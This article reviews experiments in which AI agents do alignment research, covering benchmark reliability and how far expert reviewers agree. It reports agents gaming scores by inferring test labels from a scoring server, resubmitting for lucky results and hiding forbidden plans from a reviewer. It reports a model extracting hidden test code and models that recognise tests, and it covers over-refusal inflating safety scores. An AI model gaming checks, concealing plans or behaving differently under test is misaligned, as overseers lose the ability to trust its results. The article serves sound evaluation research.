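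Many of the methods were fairly simple. One trained the student first on the labels the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another treated a label as more reliable if examples with similar internal representations in the strong model had the same label, and trained the student only on the best-supported half of the data. It scored 0.75, and the authors found it one of the stranger ideas.

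A more complex method scored 0.93. It searched the strong model's internals for a pattern that seemed to track the right answer and gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher. It then adjusted the student so that its choice did not depend on which reply came first, and combined the answers of 16 students trained this way.

The agents' methods became more complex early on, but later the scores kept rising while complexity stayed about the same, which suggests the agents were not simply piling up tricks. Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods, and they report that checking them took far less time than proposing them would have. This supports Leike's claim that research is easier to check than to do, at least for methods of this kind. Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas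 that are hard to verify.

The comparison with humans was uneven. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The agents also worked far more hours than two people can in a week. The result is therefore better evidence of what a large, cheap search can find than of whether an agent is a better researcher than a person.

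### New tasks and a production model

The team applied two of the methods that the agents had found on the chat data to maths and coding, changing only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the best human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. That second method relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, and those guesses were much worse for code.

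The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's production models. The improvement was 0.5 points, small enough to be noise. The news page and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe the method as the agents' most effective one, but the technical post, which is more specific, identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. That method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, then corrects the labels using the strong model's own preferences. If the technical post is right, the failure on Sonnet 4 is little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

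It does show how a method can depend on its original setting. On the production data, the strong model's preferences between two replies were too weak to correct many labels. The authors suspect their measurement was too crude, because they asked the model only to choose A or B and gave it no room to reason. But they also conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they work with, and that a method will transfer only if the new setting has the same features.

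### Shortcuts nobody had foreseen

The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the right answers. Some trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one that scored highest. Others used the scoring server's responses to work out test labels. Some ran the code they were supposed to judge, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

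None of the authors had predicted any of these shortcuts, although they had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on. For example, they had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not reveal the answer. When they patched the environment, the agents found new shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and cheated in the same ways.

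According to Anthropic, the team detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts. The agents found so many shortcuts on maths and coding that the team used only the chat data for hill-climbing and kept the other two tasks to test whether methods transferred.

On maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the harder test examples, which contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. The 0.97 comes from test data that the agents could score themselves against any number of times, and the best of many scores tends to be too high. The 0.94 on maths is better evidence that the method works, because the agents had developed it on a different task.

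### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is measured by a single score, and people chose the problem partly because a solution might later help train AI on fuzzier tasks. The August experiment instead addressed problems developers already have with their models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether agents could train a range of common failures out of small open models. They also published the work on Anthropic's alignment blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

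For each failure, the team chose three to five benchmarks and an open model of two to seven billion parameters that did badly on them. Their measure resembles PGR, but its upper limit is a perfect score:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 has closed 80 per cent of the gap to a perfect score of 1. A small model may be unable to reach a perfect score, so closing 40 per cent of this gap is not necessarily worse than a PGR of 0.5.

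The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these figures, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. The team chose it over the ordinary average because it rewards improvement on every benchmark. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 63 per cent, but the geometric mean is only 43 per cent. If the third benchmark does not improve at all, the geometric mean is zero.

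The table shows the best method's score for each failure, as Chen and colleagues report it. The scores come from the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
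| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
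| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### How the agents worked

In each run, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods. Five research agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose an idea, write the training program and train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went onto a leaderboard that all five agents could read.

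The team had learned from the shortcuts in April. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions, and they had to submit a trained model instead of predictions. They could not use benchmark data or train on answers from a stronger model. Before each training run, an AI monitor read the code to check that it followed these rules.

The agents also had to write a short paper explaining the reasoning, training procedure and data behind each method before they knew how well it worked. The system then locked the paper so that an agent could not invent a new rationale after seeing the score. A second monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper's description or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work.

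Most of the methods stayed close to the published literature. On power seeking, 95 per cent of the methods trained the model to prefer one of two answers, usually with a standard technique. On sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Staying close to the literature makes the methods easier for people to check, but it also means the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents can produce new research ideas.

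In separate runs on sycophancy and power seeking, the team accepted only ideas that an AI judge rated surprising. The scores were as good or better, but in audits the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

### Did the models really improve?

For each failure, the team kept secret one further benchmark that tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a different form. For prompt injection, for example, it tested models that were using tools. The operating system blocked the research agents from reading the hidden data. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method did better on the hidden benchmark than the untrained model.

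The team also audited the models with Petri, an automated auditing tool in which the auditing model makes up its own scenarios. An AI judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). The trained models scored better on almost every failure, whether the conversation lasted one, three or five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

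The team used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so the audit is a more independent test of those methods than the benchmark is. The audit still depends on an AI judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge.

A higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. For deception and prompt injection, the team audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The untrained model's deception rating was 7.5. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard worsened it to 8.1, despite a benchmark score above zero. A method near the middle lowered it to 5.4, about the same as the winner's 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model was rated 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1.

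The audit therefore detected little or no further gain in safety from the second half of the rise in scores. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they tested only four methods for each of two failures. The small models may already have been about as safe as they could get.

The gains also came with some loss of capability. The team rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, its mathematics or its ability to follow instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, and a method failed only if its whole range of plausible scores lay below the untrained model's range, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following got worse for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the failures, and the winning method for reward hacking lost 10 points in mathematics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge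 that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

### Optimising a single benchmark

The team showed that several benchmarks were needed by removing all but one. On prompt injection, agents that saw a single score closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that they had not optimised for, the same method closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse.

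The team repeated this on jailbreaks with three groups of eight agents, and each group optimised for a different benchmark. A typical agent's best method closed 69, 24 and 79 per cent of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the team tried each group's winning method on benchmarks the group had not optimised for, the average change was close to zero.

A single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing more requests. A model that refuses everything is safe against jailbreaks but useless. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods that the team rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had higher average safety scores than those it accepted (95 per cent against 43 per cent on one, and 80 per cent against 29 per cent on the other). In the worst cases, the model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

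Each of these groups had an objective score and raised it. The agents could not have learned from the score that their method worked nowhere else. The team found out by comparing with other benchmarks, and it could not have predicted from the benchmarks themselves how well the results would carry over.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, the team recruited 28 people who had published on at least one of the ten failures. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year, and the average was 2.5 years. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. AI assistants could help them search for papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. The team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

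The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10 per cent of the gap and the agents closed 67 per cent. On sycophancy, the best human idea closed 12 per cent and the agents closed 26. People came closer on deception, where their strongest ideas closed 51 and 68 per cent and the agents closed 82.

Every human idea scored zero on reward hacking and social bias, though an idea that scored zero could still have had some value, because a method gets zero if it fails a capability check or leaves even one benchmark unimproved. These zeros lowered the headline average of 6.4 hours for the agents to overtake the best human idea. On reward hacking, the agents did so with practically their first attempt. The average was 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea scored above zero.

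The authors do not call this a direct comparison, mainly because the people had one attempt and no feedback. The agents could see a score, fix problems and try again, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 methods. The authors add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

On deception, the best human and agent ideas were basically the same. Both trained the model on the honest answers it gave without pressure, so that it would give the same answers under pressure. They differed mainly in details that a researcher would normally improve after seeing the first results. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from repeated testing. An experiment that gave people the same feedback could settle this.

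Agents can run repeated tests cheaply. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors, and an idea that took a human researcher eight hours cost $1,200.

The researchers also tested whether people could help by setting the direction. Agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own. Giving each agent in a team of five a different human idea did not help either, because the agents converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts. In April, by contrast, varied starting directions had helped a lot. However, the August agents all began with a survey of published methods, so even those without a human idea had plenty of human research to draw on.

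### Larger models and several failures at once

Fixing one failure can make another worse, and the main experiment would not have detected this. The team therefore ran two longer tests, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, using Petri audits to improve ten aspects of safety at once. These aspects overlapped with the original ten failures but also included others, such as self-harm and child safety.

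The team took the geometric mean over only the aspects that improved, then multiplied it by the share of the ten aspects that improved. An ordinary geometric mean would have been zero whenever one aspect failed to improve. Under the team's formula, a method that closed half the gap on one aspect and improved nothing else would score 5 per cent.

The best accepted methods scored 21.6 per cent on the smaller model and 38.7 per cent on the larger one. Many methods improved all ten aspects, so fixing one failure did not seem to conflict much with fixing the others, but it did conflict with helpfulness. One method for the smaller model scored 48 per cent and beat the best accepted method on nine of the ten aspects, but the team rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. Excessive refusal played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

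A final test was closer to how a company might use automated researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap in the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

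This result is stronger than April's test on Sonnet 4, but it does not show that 2,400 examples can replace the full training. The agent had spent those 60 hours optimising the same kind of audit score that the comparison uses. The audit covered only the ten failures, and the early version had already learned from some alignment data. The authors did not test whether the improvements in any of their models would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

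### Cheating under closer supervision

After the main runs, an AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the suspicious cases and confirmed 39, or 2.4 per cent of all methods. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group.

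None of the 39 became a winning method, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The safeguards seem to have worked better than those in April. But the 2.4 per cent counts only cheating that the monitor found, and the reviewer was the same model as the researchers, so Pfau's concern about closely related models making the same mistakes applies here too. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or overfit the hidden data.

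### What people contributed

The two versions of the August paper report essentially the same results, but the preprint's wording is closer to the evidence than the blog version's. The preprint drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. It says the methods "largely" preserve general capability, a qualifier missing from the blog version's results section. The preprint's summary also makes clear that the human ideas were "one-shot".

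The two versions also differ in how they explain why this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate. Both cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning that errors can pass unnoticed when research depends on flawed human judgement. In the blog version, Chen and colleagues say that here "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The preprint refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because AI judges grade some of the benchmarks and people selected all of them.

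That selection took a lot of judgement. For each benchmark, the team read about 25 questions and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were right, that the benchmark measured something the others did not, and that the model was really misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. They also chose models with clear room for improvement and decided which failures counted as the same kind, since a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies because someone told it to.

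In April, people similarly picked the two models, prepared the data and moved the hill-climbing to the chat task when the other tasks proved too easy to cheat on. Anthropic describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. Wen and colleagues expect designing such measures to become the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents propose and test more of the ideas.

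Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine the results. This works only for failures that somebody has already recognised and learned to measure. A failure that first appears in a more capable model may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster on earlier generations of models to predict which failures the next one will have, but its training data would consist of failures that people had already noticed.

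## When does a good score mislead?

A score can be computed correctly and still support a wrong conclusion. When someone keeps only the best of many results, its score is partly due to luck. A grader can reject good work or accept bad work. Even when luck and grading errors are small, the score may measure something other than the property its name suggests. Each problem has its own remedies, which mostly don't help with the others.

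### Keeping the best of many scores

In the August experiment on alignment failures, the agents' result for each failure was the best of roughly 150 methods. A short calculation shows how far luck can raise such a result. Each method's score has two parts:

observed score = true quality + noise

The noise comes from chance, such as which questions happen to be on the test. Suppose that true quality and noise are independent and that both follow a normal distribution. The test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality:

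reliability = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

A method with an above-average score is probably both better and luckier than average. The reliability says how much of its lead to credit to quality:

expected true lead = reliability × observed lead

Both leads are measured from the average method. The formula also holds for the winner, because once the average is known, the other methods' scores provide no further information about the winner's quality.

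The best of 150 independent scores lies about 2.65 standard deviations above the average. If the scores have a reliability of 0.5, only about 1.3 of those standard deviations reflect a true difference, and the rest is measurement error.

For example, suppose the methods' true scores average 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A test of 400 questions adds noise of about the same size, so the reliability is 0.5. The winner will typically score 69.4 per cent, but its true score will be about 64.7 per cent. A test of 1,600 questions halves the noise and raises the reliability to 0.8. The winner will then typically score 67.4 per cent, with a true score of about 65.9 per cent, so the longer test typically leads to a better choice of method even though the winning score is lower.

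Choosing the method with the best score is still the right decision, and trying more methods tends to find better ones. But it is a mistake to report the winning score as an estimate of the method's quality, and human researchers make it too. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) sampled 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that 53 estimated the benefits of a decision rule in a way that is prone to this error.

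### Methods that build on one another

Research agents copy and adapt each other's methods, so their attempts are not independent. If the 150 methods were 15 families of near-identical ones, the winner would score only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and the correction for luck would be smaller. But a search that builds on its own results can go wrong in other ways.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, a program scored them on a small set of questions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang measured the real change on 600 held-out questions.

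After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. Keeping every change that scores better is risky when most changes are harmful. Suppose a change makes the model one point worse and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of one point. About 16 per cent of the time, the change will still look like an improvement, with an average apparent gain of about half a point, and the loop will record it as progress.

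Reusing the same questions raises the final score further, because each round again favours versions that happen to suit those questions. In Hu and Tang's main study, loops that reused 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In another test, a newer model started with already good instructions. When loops used 16 questions, their scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other.

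The simple formula gives the wrong correction here. When a version wins partly by luck, its score is hard for the next candidate to beat without similar luck. This can block useful changes as well as harmful ones. Hu and Tang therefore had to measure the effect of reuse instead of deriving it.

Some tests remain useful after repeated use. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran Claude-based research agents on eight machine learning tasks and found little overfitting. They compressed each agent's winning strategy into a message of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave it to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation set, the data that had guided the search. The fresh agent largely reproduced the result. A strategy that worked only because of quirks in particular validation examples would be hard to pass on in so few words.

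The size of the validation sets probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples, while Hu and Tang used at most 256. The agents' instructions and access to the validation data matter too. When Bertran and colleagues let agents see that data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

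### Fresh data, fewer queries and fixed plans

The standard remedy for selection is to test the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions of the instructions on 64 questions that the search had not used, which took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But that error is still as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

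Held-out data also become less reliable as a test when researchers use them to choose between solutions. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a research agent that handles this by splitting the data. One hidden set guides the search, a second is used only to pick the final solution, and a third measures that solution's quality. They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, caused the overfitting reported in earlier studies. If so, larger and more consistent tests would help such agents more than hiding the test data more strictly.

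Where memorisation is a danger, researchers can limit what each query reveals. In one experiment, Bertran and colleagues told each agent only whether its latest model had beaten the previous best. With 50 submissions, about 14 million possible sequences of replies end in a seventh improvement, which amounts to roughly 24 bits of information, far too little to reveal 5,000 answers. Bertran and colleagues prove that, with 95 per cent confidence, the measured accuracy of each improved model up to the seventh is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. The agents did at least as well with this feedback as with full scores.

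The guarantee covers only new examples of the same kind as the old ones, not another model or another type of task. No limit on queries will rule out a shortcut that works on all examples of one kind.

Researchers can also select among their own analyses, but they can prevent this by fixing the plan before they see the results. Hu and Tang found in early runs that their loops seemed to make a model worse at sorting bank customers' questions. They then wrote down their hypotheses and comparisons before running a larger study, and the loss did not reappear. Stricter rules for accepting changes had improved isolated decisions, but in the larger study they did not improve whole runs.

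A fixed plan makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. It does not help if the planned measure was a bad one.

### Faulty graders

Fresh questions don't help if the grader marks the answers wrongly. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI coding ability for two years. It has 500 problems taken from real software projects. The model sees a description of a bug and has to change the code, and a program then runs tests the model has not seen. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024.

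*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests checked for details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

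The 59.4 per cent comes to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If nobody can solve them without inside knowledge, a model that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so real progress could raise it only slightly.

The problems come from public code, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. So flawed tests lowered scores while memorization raised them. Repeating the result on another leading model would not have exposed the memorization, because that model had probably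 seen the problems too.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, the best models must have passed some broken ones, possibly because some tests were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes.

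Audits like these are the main remedy for a faulty grader, but they are slow and uncertain. In the second audit, AI agents working under a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The engineers named weak tests as the most common flaw in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. An audit can also miss flaws because of which problems it covers. The first audit examined only problems that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work.

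### How should a grader count cheating?

Even a grader that works as designed needs a rule for results an agent got by cheating. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the measurement uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

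In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

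| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. This may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative.

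The measurement was meant to help METR judge whether the model could fully automate AI research, which would be a serious safety concern. But METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied largely on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

Better-protected tests would reduce the problem, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Even with both changes, a rule is still needed because someone has to decide which clever solutions count as cheating.

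### Passing the tests and being usable

Software tests mostly check whether code does a particular job. A project's maintainers also care whether others can understand the code, whether it breaks anything else and whether it is documented. An agent can therefore pass every test with work that the maintainers would reject.

METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The reviewers estimated that a passing solution would take 26 minutes to fix on average, for tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours.

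A larger study followed in March 2026, in which METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 solutions by five AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without telling them which were which. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human solutions. METR adjusted for this inconsistency and found that maintainers would still reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that did not fix the problem or that broke something else.

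The choice of grader also changes estimates of what AI can do. In the same study, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because the tasks varied little in length.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was from 2025, and later ones may do better.

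Maintainers' approval is also a proxy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had made to speed up software. Of 30 that maintainers had accepted, nine gave no significant improvement or made the software slower on the main workload. The accompanying tests offered little protection, since in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old code. Agents seem to write weak tests often. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) studied 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2 per cent contained weak explicit checks or none.

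An automated safety researcher that writes both an experiment and its tests could have the same problem.

### Measuring the wrong property

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Code can pass its tests and still be unusable, which means the tests have poor construct validity as a measure of usability. Similar gaps in safety research can be harder to see, because nobody can tell whether a model is honest by looking at it, as maintainers can tell what is wrong with a piece of code.

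For example, a benchmark for deception, one of the ten failures in the August experiment, would confuse lies with mistakes if it only counted false statements. Suppose a small model makes 40 false statements in answer to 100 questions under pressure. When asked the same questions neutrally, it repeats 25 of the false statements, which look like mistakes. The other 15 look like lies. A larger model knows more and makes only 30 false statements, but 5 are mistakes and 25 are lies. It would score better on the benchmark even though it lies more often.

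Comparing each answer with the model's neutral answer is a better measure, but it assumes that the neutral answer shows what the model believes. A model may give different answers only because it is unsure, or because it treats the pressure as an invitation to play a character. If it lies both with and without pressure, the comparison counts the lie as a mistake.

A developer can also directly improve the result of such a comparison by training the model to give the same answers with and without pressure, as the best methods did in August. This is a sensible way to reduce one kind of lying, but it does not necessarily make a model honest in other situations. The winning method closed 82 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks, but achieved only 28 per cent of the possible improvement in the separate audit.

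The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the audit and the benchmarks score behaviour differently. Still, the gap between them suggests that the benchmarks cover only part of what the audit treats as deception. Finding this required a test built in a different way, since more questions of the same kind would not have revealed it.

Combining several measures into one score can hide a serious decline in one of them. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an "inversion", in which a candidate gets a higher overall score by damaging a part of the system that matters. Suppose one training method raises scores on nine of ten safety measures by 10 points each and lowers the tenth by 30, while another method raises all ten by 5. The first has the higher average gain, 6 points against 5, but a developer may have good reason to prefer the second. Reporting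 each result separately makes the damage visible, but people still have to decide which parts to measure and how much harm to any one part is acceptable.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is meant to show how a model behaves in ordinary use. If the model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave differently, and the score will then reflect only its behaviour during tests.

Models sometimes reason about being tested. When GPT-5.2 added the parameter it remembered from the release notes, its reasoning, as published by OpenAI, included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model was shaping its code to suit a grader it could not see. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. Neither observation shows that a model hid dangerous behaviour.

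A model that recognises when it is being tested could score much better than it would behave in real use. Suppose a model would act harmfully in 10 per cent of real cases, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in all of them. It will then act harmfully in only 1 per cent of tests. Fresh questions, limits on queries and a plan fixed in advance would not change that figure, and a larger test would only estimate it more precisely.

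A low misbehaviour score could come from a safer model or from one that is better at recognising tests. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, since it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

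Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work and monitor how a model behaves when employees use it. METR also supports OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But researchers cannot be sure that a test looks real to a model more capable than the ones they designed it for. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

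Using several kinds of measure helps if they fail for different reasons. A benchmark with fixed questions, an audit with invented scenarios, and records of real use are less likely to share a flaw than three benchmarks of the same design. But if a model recognises both the benchmark and the audit as tests, their agreement adds little evidence. Most of the evidence then has to come from the records of real use, which cover only situations that have already arisen.

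## How well do human experts judge safety research?

When developers can't use a score to tell whether a piece of safety research is good, they usually ask experienced researchers. Without ground truth, nobody can directly test whether those researchers are right, but one can test whether they agree. Experts can agree and still be wrong, as physicists were about the aether. But if two experts disagree about which of two proposals is better, at least one of them is wrong or the question has no single answer.

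### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The most direct test is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows programme, in which ten safety researchers judged AI-written research proposals. The team wanted a benchmark of research taste for AI models, but first had to find out how much people agree with each other.

The team started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each one, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks in real use. The team added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, which left 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in total.

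The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them judged the proposals for each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements over the five questions for an hour, and each researcher revised their scores.

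The two pairs never talked to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's judgements against the other's. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent.

Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement was higher only when a researcher reported strong confidence, at 59 per cent before discussion and 68 per cent after. Averaging two partners' first scores gave 57 per cent, so discussion seems to have done more than average their views. However, the 68 per cent comes from only 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points.

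The team also recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 per cent of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6 per cent both found the text confusing, and in 9 per cent one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. More time and clearer writing would probably fix most of these. In 23 per cent, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise. An experiment could settle some of those disputes, but only after someone had decided to run it. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment would settle.

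### What the final 92 pairs measure

A benchmark needs correct answers, and the raw judgements agreed only 53 per cent of the time, too rarely to provide them. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Allowing pairs from different questions gave 166 pairs. They then dropped some so that no proposal appeared more than ten times, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

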